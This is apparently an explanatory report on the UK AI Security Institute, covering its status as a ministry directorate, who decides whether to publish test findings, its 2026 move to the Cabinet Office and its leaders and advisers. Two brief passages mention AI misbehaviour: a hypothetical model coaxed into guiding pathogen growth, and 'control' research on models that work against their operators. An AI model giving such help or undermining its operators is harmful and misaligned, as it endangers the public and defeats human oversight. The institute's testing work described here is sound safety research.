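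The Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023) criticised the tests as poorly calibrated to the modern state and pointed out that they had not changed since 2010. It argued that governments also create bodies for reasons the tests leave out, such as making decisions that have to outlast the political cycle. That reason would suit an institute promised funding for the rest of the decade. The Institute for Government also thinks the "last resort" rule can do damage, and partly blames it for the abolition of useful bodies such as the Audit Commission, which oversaw local council audits.

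### Who decides whether to publish a fault

Suppose the institute is testing a model three weeks before its release, and the red team finds that, with some coaxing, the model will guide an untrained person through a dangerous step in growing a pathogen. Meanwhile, the company is talking to ministers about building a large data centre in the north of England. Whatever the institute's legal form, the testers would tell the company at once and nobody would publish the instructions. But the legal form could affect whether and when the public learns that the model failed.

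In a directorate, the director could probably publish a routine technical paper without asking anyone. A finding like this one would almost certainly go to ministers first. Investment officials and the press office might comment on the draft, and then the secretary of state would decide whether to publish it. There might be a good reason to wait, such as giving the company time to fix the fault, or a bad one, such as the data centre. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the secretary of state would not have to give a reason or even mention that the report existed. The director could argue, try again after the release, or resign. A complaint under the Civil Service Code would make sense if ministers wanted officials to mislead people, but staying silent is not usually misleading. A journalist who had heard about the report could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the ministry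 could try to refuse on grounds of national security or commercial interests.

The directorate has advantages in this story too. The minister might read the finding the same day and could phone the company's chief executive about it. Ministers discussing a data centre also have something to bargain with.

An executive agency would have a framework document, a published agreement with the ministry about who decides what. If that document let the agency's chief executive decide what to publish, the warning could go out without a minister's approval. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which is an executive agency, regularly publishes safety warnings about companies' drugs. A minister could still lawfully order the chief executive to hold the warning back, since the agency is legally part of the ministry. But doing so would be politically risky, because the order would contradict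 a public document and the chief executive, as an accounting officer, has to face MPs in person.

If Parliament had created the institute by an Act like the OBR's, with a duty to report and full discretion over how, its board would decide when to publish. The minister might get a copy a day early, as a courtesy, and could ask for a delay but not insist on one. Ministers would have to use slower methods, such as cutting the budget, choosing a more compliant chair when the post next fell vacant, or asking Parliament to change the Act.

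Much would depend on how Parliament wrote that Act, because a statute can also forbid publication. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the competition authority's staff can commit a crime by disclosing information they have collected about a business, except for permitted purposes. Independence alone would not guarantee access to models either. If companies could still refuse tests, the company in this example could respond to a damaging report by withholding its next model, and an independent board would have little to offer it in return. The company could also do this to a directorate. Clifford told MPs that the companies' summit promise to allow testing was not binding, and that in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow".

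### Why ministers chose a directorate

The founding paper does not state the institute's legal form or justify it. DSIT called the institute an "evolution" of the taskforce. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the technology secretary (Donelan, 2023) described a move "into a more permanent structure" without specifying what kind. The best evidence for the government's reasons is what ministers and officials told Parliament over the next few weeks.

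One reason was speed. The Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Large language models* (2023) records a Lords evidence session on 28 November 2023 with Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, and two officials. Lizzie Greenhalgh, who worked on AI regulation at DSIT, told the peers that an advantage of doing without a statute was that "we can do things right now, today", so the institute could work without waiting for legislation. Camrose added that the government's approach had let it move quickly without "too many brand-new bodies that need to stand on their own", and had lowered the risk of confusing overlaps between new bodies and old ones.

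Both were talking about AI regulation as a whole, and Greenhalgh brought in the institute as an example. Their answers are good evidence that DSIT liked avoiding an Act, but weaker evidence that anyone compared a directorate with the alternatives. An executive agency doesn't need an Act either, so the wish to avoid one can't fully explain the choice of a directorate.

The approvals process probably explains part of the rest. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023 and it opened on 2 November. To create an agency, DSIT would have needed a business case and the consent of two other sets of ministers before that announcement. Under the same guidance, ministries had to place new arm's-length bodies at least 60 miles from Whitehall unless they won an exemption, which would have been awkward for a team whose selling point was being close to the prime minister. Agencies also exist to carry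 out a ministry's executive work rather than advise on policy, and the institute was to advise ministers as well as test models. A directorate raised none of these problems, and the taskforce was already inside DSIT.

Camrose also seemed to distrust formal structures. The government had recently disbanded the AI Council, its panel of outside advisers. He told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that the council's members had reached the end of their terms, and complained that its quarterly meetings had slowed the ministry down because officials were always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the last one. He wanted experts he could consult when he needed them. An institute with an independent board would have brought back some of what he had complained about.

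Other arguments that ministers and officials made in 2023 explain why the state should test AI models, but not why a directorate should do it. Some were the founding paper's points about outside checks and secret knowledge. Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technology, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that evaluation was a young science, and that public money does most good at that stage. Donelan added that tests bearing on national security could have legal consequences for private firms. None of this requires a minister to have the final say, since AWE handles nuclear weapons secrets at arm's length.

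In the founding paper, independence means independence from the AI companies. DSIT wanted "external evaluations independent of commercial pressures" and did not consider pressure from ministers. This focus made sense in 2023, when the companies held nearly all the information.

Later ministers also said little about the institute's form. Asked about giving it regulatory powers, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, restated the government's ambition to legislate on the most powerful AI systems. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the institute's role as building up evidence about risks to inform government decisions. If that is its role, a directorate is a natural choice, because the main reader of its work is the minister. But the founding paper had also promised "publicly accountable evaluations", and a directorate is much less suited to providing them.

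### The National Cyber Security Centre

The government had already built a similar body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in October 2016 to protect the country from cyberattacks and advise businesses and the public. It brought together several smaller government teams. Like the institute, it has a public brand, a chief executive with a media profile and a London headquarters, but no legal identity of its own. It is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which employs its staff. It is not a regulator and relies heavily on companies' willingness to work with it.

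The NCSC and AISI differ mainly in their parent organisations. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, whose functions, including advice on protecting information, are set out in the Intelligence Services Act 1994. The Act puts a director in charge of GCHQ's operations and requires that director to ensure it does nothing to further the interests of a political party. DSIT's work on AI safety had no equivalent Act behind it. A prime minister could reorganise the NCSC, but could not wind up GCHQ by announcement, as Burnham did with DSIT. The NCSC is also further from the officials whose job is to attract technology investment, because the minister responsible for GCHQ is the foreign secretary.

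The NCSC has faced a situation close to the data centre example. From 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, whose equipment several British phone networks used, paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined its products for weaknesses. A board led by the head of the NCSC oversaw the centre's work. In February 2018 Huawei promised Theresa May's government that it would spend £3 billion in Britain. That July the board reported that it could give "only limited assurance" about the risks to national security, and the government published the report. The March 2019 report was harsher and criticised Huawei's slow progress in fixing its engineering. The government still decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply a limited part of the country's 5G networks, but reversed that decision in July after new American sanctions.

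So a unit with no legal identity of its own can publish damaging findings about a company that ministers want to keep on good terms with. It helped that the board had been set up to report every year to the prime minister's national security adviser, because people would have noticed a missing report. The institute could adopt annual reporting without a new legal form. Copying the NCSC's secrecy would be less wise. The NCSC is outside the Freedom of Information Act because it is part of GCHQ, whereas the public can at least send requests to the institute's ministry.

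## What happened to the institute when its department was abolished in 2026?

Andy Burnham became prime minister on Monday 20 July 2026 and the next day abolished DSIT, the only ministry the institute had ever belonged to. Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) noted that newspapers had predicted the move over the weekend. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, announced the decision to Parliament in a written statement, HLWS298, on Burnham's behalf. She told peers that the changes would take practical effect that day "where possible" (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*).

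### Where DSIT's work went

Burnham divided DSIT among three ministries. Science and innovation went to the business ministry, which he renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture ministry, which regained "digital" in its name. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy and the institute.

Some closely related work went to different departments. The Cabinet Office now leads on getting civil servants to use AI, but the Incubator for AI went to the culture ministry as part of the digital service. The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests public money in British AI companies, went to BIST. Cyber policy also went to the culture ministry, and The Record noted that this separated it from AI security work for the first time. This split is awkward for the institute, which spends much of its time testing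 how well AI models can hack.

Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government observed in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that most of these moves returned responsibilities to where they had been before 2023. The institute had no earlier department to return to, so the government had to choose one. The reason it gave had little to do with safety. The UK government's fact sheet described a push to get the civil service using AI, and listed the institute among the responsibilities the government was moving "to deliver this step change". Smith's written statement gave the same justification. Neither document explained how a team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models would help officials adopt them. Burnham probably wanted AI policy at the centre of government and moved the institute along with it.

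The idea of abolishing the department may have come from the Cabinet Office, which gained from the change. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* cites unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who said the decision originated there and Burnham's team signed it off afterwards. No 10 and DSIT refused to comment. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that officials at the centre of government had "always been a bit annoyed" about losing the digital teams to DSIT in 2024.

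### The new centre of government

Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC) inside the Cabinet Office. It contains 10 Downing Street, a new office in Manchester called No 10 North, and the Cabinet Office teams that directly serve the prime minister and cabinet. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, runs it, and Louise Haigh, the minister for the Cabinet Office, was expected to provide political leadership. The Institute for Government had recommended an office like this in 2024, and its chief executive called the decision "long overdue". Dunlop called the closure of DSIT a mistake the same week.

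The UK government's fact sheet of 22 July said the institute was moving to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, its *AI to power change at the heart of government* said responsibility for the institute was moving to the OPMC. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, also told the Lords that the institute would be part of the OPMC, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Both descriptions can be true because the OPMC is part of the Cabinet Office.

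The OPMC also houses the 2026 AI Taskforce, which is supposed to transform public services and increase growth. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, who had just resigned as science minister. The government cited the Vaccine Taskforce as its model and credited Vallance with leading that body, though Kate Bingham chaired it. It also praised the Vaccine Taskforce's "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". Accountability is less clear in the AI Taskforce, because Vallance reports directly to Burnham while the taskforce reports to Romeo and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who also "leads" it.

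Narayan is the first British AI minister to attend cabinet. He holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST, so he works with a more senior minister in each, Haigh and Jonathan Reynolds. A member of the House of Lords wondered in Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled* whether Narayan himself knew who he reported to "and in what order".

On 30 November, Burnham also announced an AI cabinet committee, with himself as chair. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can take decisions for the whole government. According to 10 Downing Street's press release *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, this one is to deal with both the opportunities and the safety of AI. The release did not list the other members.

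The table shows how much of this the government had put in writing in those announcements.

| Link | What the government announced |
|---|---|
| Vallance and the prime minister | Vallance reports to him directly |
| 2026 AI Taskforce and its superiors | It reports to Romeo and Narayan |
| Narayan, Haigh and Reynolds | A joint post in two ministries, with no order of seniority |
| The institute and the Cabinet Office | The institute moves there, within the OPMC |
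| The institute and a named senior official | Nothing |
| The institute and the 2026 AI Taskforce | Nothing, except that both are in the OPMC |
| The institute and the AI cabinet committee | Nothing |

Under the usual rules for a directorate, the institute's directors answer to a more senior official in the Cabinet Office, who answers to ministers. Narayan evidently speaks for the institute in public, and the directors can also write to the prime minister, as they did to Burnham in November.

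The most important separation is between the institute and the 2026 AI Taskforce. The institute has never had the job of promoting AI, but if Narayan or Romeo put it under the taskforce, its model testers would work for a unit meant to spread the technology and make money from it. The July announcements neither did this nor ruled it out.

### A decision without a vote

MPs and peers did not vote on the institute's move, because a prime minister can divide work among ministers as he likes. A written statement informed Parliament of the decision, and less than a day later peers forced a minister to answer an urgent question about it. On 3 August, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to three ministers. She complained that they still had not confirmed a list, published in the press, of which DSIT teams were going where (Markson, 2026, *Committee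 chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). She asked for answers by 21 August.

Some parts of a reorganisation do need legal steps. A new secretary of state takes an oath before the King, and the Privy Council (2026) recorded Reynolds doing so on 21 July as Secretary of State for "Business Innovation, Science and Trade (Business and Trade)". The words in brackets are the office's old title, presumably because that was still its legal name. Moving powers that an Act has given to a particular minister also requires a legal instrument. After Sunak created DSIT and three other ministries in 2023, the government made an Order to transfer specific statutory functions from the old secretaries of state to the new ones. The Order also moved responsibility for the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block company takeovers, to the Cabinet Office (UK government, 2023).

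The institute had no statutory functions, so Burnham could decide what happened to it without legislation. An Act would have protected its duties, but he could still have changed which minister was responsible for it.

### Money, staff and contracts

The institute's funding survived the move and then grew. In the Lords, Anderson confirmed that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, would keep its £9.22 billion budget. When Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, asked her whether the institute could keep up its momentum, she talked about Narayan's seat in cabinet instead. The government gave a firmer assurance in October, when it promised the institute an extra £120 million, separate from £100 million for a new laboratory to detect biological threats. By 30 November Downing Street was citing £500 million in the budget for a package covering frontier AI testing, cyber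 defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much of this was for the institute, or whether the £120 million was included.

A DSIT statement dated 14 July, a week before Burnham closed the ministry, set out who answered to Parliament for the department's spending. Under the normal rule, the Cabinet Office's accounting officer became responsible for the institute's money when the institute moved. The July fact sheet does not cover the handover or its date.

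It does not deal with pay either. Staff who move between ministries normally keep their existing terms at first, and Dunlop lists aligning salaries later as one of the costs of any reorganisation. This matters more for the institute than for most teams, because it competes with AI companies for researchers, and a new ministry could take a different view of what specialists should earn.

Evidence about data systems comes from other teams. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the Incubator for AI, said that people affected by the 2024 move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT had only switched to new laptops two years later, in the week that Burnham broke up DSIT. The institute's large experiments may be easier to protect, because they can run on national computing facilities such as Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which doesn't depend on an office network. But DSIT had been responsible for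 both the institute and much of that computing programme, and the fact sheet did not name the ministry that would take over the machines.

The institute's contracts legally belonged to the technology secretary, a post Burnham also abolished. The tender notice for *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, for example, lists DSIT as the buyer. Governments normally use an Order like the one in 2023 to transfer rights and liabilities to another minister, and suppliers usually see little change beyond a new name on the invoices.

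Agreements with AI companies are more delicate because the companies can leave them, but at least one important relationship continued after the move. On 9 September, about six weeks after the move, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told the radio station LBC that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). Anthropic was reported at the time to be withholding its latest model from the institute, but according to later accounts this was because of a request from the White House, not the change of ministry.

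### The case for the move

The main argument for the move is that it brought the institute closer to the prime minister. AI can affect defence, policing, hospitals and jobs within the same month, and a warning from inside the prime minister's office should reach the people who can act on it faster than one sent through a technology secretary. Burnham told the Commons in September that giving Narayan a seat at the cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government.

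The best evidence that being in the Cabinet Office helped the institute get the prime minister's attention comes from late November, when Burnham spoke to the institute directly, quoted its letter to MPs and took charge of AI safety himself. But he had been in office for four months by then. The Week's press round-up, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, cited a Financial Times judgement that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it took a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, along with the letter, to get him "truly exercised". The institute had also been close to Sunak while it was in DSIT, so being in the Cabinet Office is not the only way to get a prime minister's attention. Being there may have made the November conversations easier to arrange.

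Supporters also expect the move to give AI policy more reach across ministries. The Institute of Directors saw logic in this, and suggested in *After DSIT* that a position nearer the centre of government might make it easier to coordinate AI policy with energy and employment policy, for instance. Onwurah's committee had already argued that the Cabinet Office, rather than DSIT, should have housed the government's digital centre, although it thought reversing the 2024 move would be unrealistic.

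Dunlop responds that the Government Digital Service spent years in the Cabinet Office and still struggled to change other ministries. There is also little sign yet that the institute is using its new position to do so. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham asked the cabinet secretary to review every ministry's cyber defences, but Downing Street did not mention a role for the institute. The new cabinet committee may turn out to be the real means of coordinating ministries. Burnham created it four months after the July arrangements, which suggests that they had not been enough.

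The move may have another advantage, which ministers have not claimed. DSIT contained both the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, so the same secretary of state was responsible for testing AI companies and for investing in them. Those functions are now in different ministries, though the separation is only partial because Narayan works in both.

### The case against

Critics of the decision mostly objected to the loss of DSIT itself. It could look at AI, digital infrastructure and online safety together, and companies knew whom to call. The IoD said Narayan now lacks the "heft of a dedicated department", with its own budget and staff to carry out policy. Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, called the abolition "clearly a bad thing", though he thought Narayan was the best person to make up for it. His group and techUK had warned beforehand that abolishing the department would slow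 the institute's work.

The institute's published record since July doesn't clearly support these concerns, because testing continued and its budget rose. But the feared harm would be hard to see from outside. It might be a meeting that never took place but that a technology secretary would have arranged, or a dispute with the Treasury that nobody senior had time to fight.

The Institute for Government puts the initial cost of a new ministry at £15 million or more, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*. Dunlop wrote that lost productivity and other costs can bring the total for a restructuring to hundreds of millions. Tarassenko estimated that any such upheaval lasts 12 months, about as long as three generations of frontier models. Matt Clifford called the decision to abolish the department "a big mistake". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that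 civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

The digital service is a strong precedent for these critics. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that delays caused by the service's 2024 transfer had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's digital plans (Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). The institute had an easier transfer in one respect, because it moved in one piece. DSIT had merged the digital service with several other teams in 2024 and 2025, which meant new managers and new roles. The institute's staff could presumably keep testing models while others handled the administration. Hogarth's warning is harder to check, because several senior people changed jobs at the institute that year and people leave posts for many reasons.

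The last objection is that the institute now depends more on the prime minister. The move itself is the best evidence of how exposed it is, since Burnham changed its ministry on his second day, having said little about AI before he took office. DSIT would not have protected the institute from a hostile prime minister, but it did have a cabinet minister whose job gave them a reason to defend it when the prime minister was busy. Haigh also has the rest of the Cabinet Office to look after. Burnham's interest in AI grew quickly in November and could also fade, and his successor may want to organise the centre of government differently.

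Changes of prime minister have not harmed the institute much so far. It kept its funding and went on growing after Starmer replaced Sunak in 2024, and Burnham gave it more money within about three months of taking office. However, all three wanted Britain to be a leader in AI safety, and the institute has not yet operated under a prime minister who doesn't.

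## Who leads and advises the institute?

The institute changed most of its leaders at around the time it changed ministries. Its 2025 web page *AISI Team* listed a chair, a director, a chief technology officer and three research directors. By the end of November 2026, four of these six had left those posts. The exceptions were Ian Hogarth, who was still chair in July 2026, and Chris Summerfield, who was still a research director in June. The known reasons for leaving were a promotion, a family move to California and, in one case, unspecified personal circumstances, and nobody publicly blamed the end of DSIT.

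### Managers and advisers

The director runs the institute much as other directors run other parts of a ministry. In Whitehall, "director" is a grade as well as a job title. It ranks above deputy director and below director general, and the permanent secretary is the top official in a ministry. The institute's director therefore has staff and a budget but reports to a director general, who reports to the permanent secretary.

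In June 2026, the institute advertised for a new director. The advert, *Director AISI*, put the institute's total staff at about 200, roughly twice the number of technical staff. The director advises ministers, works with the intelligence agencies, decides what Britain wants from international cooperation on AI safety, and looks after public money. Applicants did not need to know much about AI if they could show that they learned technical subjects quickly.

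The director's boss at that point was Oliver Ilott, who had been the institute's director until DSIT promoted him to Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence, in August 2025. His official profile listed two responsibilities, the institute and "AI opportunities", meaning the benefits that the government hopes to get from the technology. In 2023 the government had deliberately given the institute no part in promoting AI, but the official above its director was now responsible for both the institute and AI promotion.

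The chair is outside this hierarchy and doesn't control the money. Hogarth, who became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, knew the AI industry and many people in it. He had co-founded Songkick, a service that tells people about concerts, then invested in more than 50 AI companies, and had co-written an annual survey of the field since 2018. Two months before his appointment, he warned in the Financial Times that the race to build "God-like AI" could end in human extinction.

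An outside chair can also speak more freely than a civil servant. In July 2026, Hogarth criticised a decision the prime minister had just taken, warning that random reorganisations make officials leave. A director who did that in public would probably have broken the Civil Service Code.

Jade Leung became vice-chair in the autumn of 2026. The Cabinet Office announced the appointment jointly with Burnham and Narayan, and said her role was to give strategic advice on AI safety and security. It did not mention any staff for her to manage, so the role seems closer to the chair's than the director's.

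### The scientists

The institute's senior scientists came from outside government and held posts in the institute as chief technology officer, chief scientist or research director.

Leung's role as chief technology officer appears to have been much broader than engineering, which is what the title covers at most companies. Her background was in policy, and she had led the governance team at OpenAI. At the institute, she helped build up the research staff and their programme of work. Narayan said she built the institute into what it had become by 2026, though he was thanking her at the time and the praise was generous.

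Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, was a machine-learning researcher who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, as he recalled in *Why I joined AISI*. He agreed to join the institute as a research director in December 2023, started the following April and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, his essay about deciding to leave, he described how the job had changed. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The rest ranged from statistics to how fast AI might develop. Over time, this shifted to 20% on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and 80% on advising most of the institute's research teams. He also advised on policy. Within days of arriving, he was helping to get the technical details right in the Seoul commitments,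 the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024.

By his account, the chief scientist was mainly an in-house adviser, though he also influenced how the institute organised its research. Soon after he joined, he and his colleagues set up a safety case team, then split it into several teams because different risks needed different methods. For example, developers already have safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons, so the institute can test those by trying to break them. When it began research on "control" (limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its operators), no developer had defences in place, so the researchers had to simulate some and then attack them.

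A research director runs a team. Applicants to the institute's 2025 advert, *Research Director*, could choose to lead the team for safeguards, control, or cyber and autonomous systems, or propose a new one. The successful candidate would set the team's vision, keep its work rigorous and help Leung and Irving with strategy for the whole institute. The first research directors included Summerfield and Yarin Gal, both professors at Oxford, and Irving, who came from DeepMind.

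Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, also managed alongside the scientists. He entered the civil service through an internship programme for students from poorer backgrounds, then joined its graduate scheme, the Fast Stream. He was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he later became deputy director of the institute's Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams. That sounds a lot like the work of Leung and the research directors, so the institute evidently did not strictly separate officials who handled administration from outsiders who handled science.

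### Who has held the posts?

The table gives the position at 30 November 2026, or the latest earlier date at which the holder's status is clear.

| Person | Post and dates | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair since June 2023, first of the taskforce; still chair in July 2026 | Technology investment; co-founder of Songkick |
| Oliver Ilott | Director from 2023 until his promotion in August 2025 | The prime minister's private office |
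| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, September 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | DSIT, as an adviser; earlier No 10 and his own startups |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer since August 2026; described as one of two directors in November | The institute's Research Unit |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, then vice-chair | OpenAI |
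| Geoffrey Irving | Research director from April 2024, later chief scientist; had left the post by 23 November 2026 | Google DeepMind; earlier OpenAI |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director; still in post in June 2026 | University of Oxford |
| Yarin Gal | Research director; had left the post by 23 November 2026 | University of Oxford |

The institute had three directors within about a year. Ilott and Beaumont were both career officials. Ilott had run the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office and, before that, led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce. Burnikell worked in the same taskforce, so some of the institute's civil servants, like its organisational model, came from the pandemic response. Beaumont had been in government since 2007 and was GCHQ's chief AI officer. His biography, *Interim Director*, also mentions crisis leadership during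 major terrorist incidents.

Beaumont started in September 2025, but the institute confirmed his appointment only after a journalist asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, published the following month. Transformer thought the choice cemented the institute's focus on national security. That is plausible, since the institute had changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" earlier that year, but his appointment was always temporary, and he returned to GCHQ after eleven months.

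De Zoete co-founded Look After My Bills, a service that moved households to cheaper energy deals, and sold it in 2019. He has since invested in more than a hundred startups, which raises questions about conflicts of interest that come up with hiring. His company went through Y Combinator, the Californian programme that gives new startups money and advice, as did Hogarth's Songkick. Since August 2026, the institute's chair and director have both been startup founders.

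From 2010 to 2013 he was a special adviser, a political appointee who helps a minister, to the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove. He was then digital director of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. A Labour government nevertheless brought him back in March 2026 as DSIT's part-time adviser on investment and AI, as Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. A Labour MP who had recently been a minister welcomed the appointment. This is modest evidence that the institute has support in both main parties, or at least that Labour ministers cared more about his experience than his politics.

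Henry De Zoete's March job was to attract investment to Britain by talking to investors and business leaders. Five months later he was in charge of the body that tests AI companies' products. He obviously knew the people involved, but an official who has just been asking companies for investment may find it awkward to give them bad news about their models. The problem would be more serious if he had held both jobs at once, but his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, records that the adviser's post ended in August.

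The same few people have also moved between the institute and the post of prime minister's AI adviser. De Zoete advised Sunak from 2023 to 2024 and led the work on setting up the institute. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the 2023 taskforce's advisory board, later advised Starmer. Leung succeeded Clifford while she was still the institute's chief technology officer. These ties are a strength that an organisation chart wouldn't show, and they largely explain why successive prime ministers have paid attention to the institute. They also mean that many of the people who tell the prime minister how well the institute is doing helped to create it.

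### Why are there two directors?

In June 2026 the institute advertised for a director and a chief research officer, who would be "equal co-leaders" with joint responsibility for its strategy, delivery and reputation. The director would lead on policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer on science. The advert for the second post, *Chief Research Officer*, made the holder "personally accountable" for the institute's scientific and technical impact. The institute sought candidates with a significant body of original research on frontier AI.

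Sharing the leadership between an official and a scientist makes sense because few people can both run a sensitive part of government and command the respect of leading AI researchers. If the scientist worked for the official, the best candidates might not apply. The reverse would make someone with no experience of Whitehall responsible for secrets and public money. The weakness is that the two may disagree, for instance over whether to spend the next few months on tests that ministers want or on research that might matter more in three years. As equals, they have to settle the matter between themselves or take it to a more senior official, who would then be deciding the institute's priorities.

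The chief research officer was to earn at least £230,000, while the director's salary was capped at £162,500. The government expected the director to stay for three years and the chief research officer for one, though neither period was binding. It seems to have expected officials to provide continuity while scientists came and went. So far, the opposite has been closer to the truth, since Irving served longer than Beaumont, and Leung remained chief technology officer under both Ilott and Beaumont.

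Burnham abolished DSIT between the adverts and the appointments. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that de Zoete had become director and Burnikell chief strategy officer. The timing fits the competition DSIT opened in June, but UKTN did not report how the government chose either man. When de Zoete took the advisory post in March, DSIT declined to tell Trendall whether it had advertised the job or considered anyone else, but said the appointment had followed the civil service's recruitment rules.

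UKTN's article did not mention a chief research officer. Then, on 30 November, the institute described its letter to Burnham as coming from its "Directors", de Zoete and Burnikell, without explaining the plural.

One possibility is that Burnikell had become the second co-leader. He knew the research programme well, and he and De Zoete wrote to the prime minister as equals. But Burnikell has spent his career as a civil servant and does not obviously fit the June advert's requirement for original research in frontier AI, and De Zoete's biography still described him as "the Director" on the day the institute published the letter.

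The simpler explanation is that "Directors" refers to civil service grade. Burnikell was a deputy director before August, and a promotion to chief strategy officer could easily have made him a director. In that case, the word would be accurate without meaning that the institute has two heads. He may also have been doing part of the missing scientist's job. Readers outside Whitehall would naturally take "Directors" to mean that the two run the institute together.

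It is less clear who leads the science. On 23 November, the AI Security Institute's careers page listed Irving as its "Former Chief Scientist". Leung had left the post of chief technology officer at the end of September, and the Cabinet Office did not name a successor when it announced the move. In October, the institute was inviting researchers to express interest in becoming research directors. Irving told them in his essay that he would love someone to "come and do my job".

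An institute with more than 100 technical staff and experienced team leaders can carry on testing for a while without a famous scientist at the top. But an entrepreneur and a career official signed the letter, which gave the prime minister a technical judgement about safety techniques. Officials in Whitehall often sign what specialists have worked out, but the institute relies more on its specialists' reputation than most ministries do. Its influence with AI companies depends on their researchers taking its judgement seriously, and a vacancy at the top of its scientific side would matter more to them than to Downing Street.

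### The advisory board

The institute inherited its advisory board from the 2023 taskforce, which named seven members in its first progress report:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
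- Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, the vice-chair

The government called this an external advisory board, but three of its seven members were serving security officials, who worked outside the taskforce but within the state. They were probably chosen because the new team wanted access to secrets. A university researcher can design a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but GCHQ knows which attacks are worth worrying about. Stokes-Lampard's place probably reflects the taskforce's early brief, which still included bringing AI into public services such as hospitals.

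The board can only advise, because the ministry makes the decisions about staff, money and publication. Board members can warn the director that a test is badly designed, or tell a minister that the institute is neglecting a serious risk, but nobody has to act on their advice.

Some of the original members soon took on other roles. Christiano became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart in April 2024, and Clifford became the prime minister's adviser. By June 2026, the AI Security Institute was describing the board as made up of "national security and machine learning leaders", the same mixture as before, but named only Bengio. It listed the board among its leaders on a page meant to impress recruits and partners, but didn't give the board's terms of reference. Bengio's name gives outsiders a reason to trust the institute, but they can't tell from it whether the institute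 takes his advice.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that governments agreed to commission at the Bletchley summit. The institute has provided the report's secretariat, so he advises an organisation whose staff have helped to produce his own report. Such overlaps are common in a young field with few senior experts. His public warnings about AI make it unlikely that he would keep quiet to please the institute, but an outside adviser with no such connection would be better placed to criticise it.

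Former staff have become another source of advice. Irving planned to continue advising the institute after moving to California to start an alignment research non-profit, and Leung became vice-chair. They know the institute's work in much more detail than a board member who sees it occasionally, but they would often be judging programmes they had started.

### Jade Leung's two jobs

In August 2025, Keir Starmer appointed Leung as his AI adviser while she remained the institute's chief technology officer. She was to split her time between Downing Street and the institute and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Clifford had left the adviser's post at the end of July for personal reasons, as Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*.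 Leung held both jobs for just over thirteen months, under two prime ministers.

The clearest advantage for the institute was that Leung could take a warning to the prime minister herself. A director's warning normally goes through a director general and a permanent secretary or a minister first, and each of them can soften or delay it. Leung was also well placed to judge a warning because she ran the technical work. A prime minister's adviser usually depends on other people's summaries of a test, but she could ask the person who had run it.

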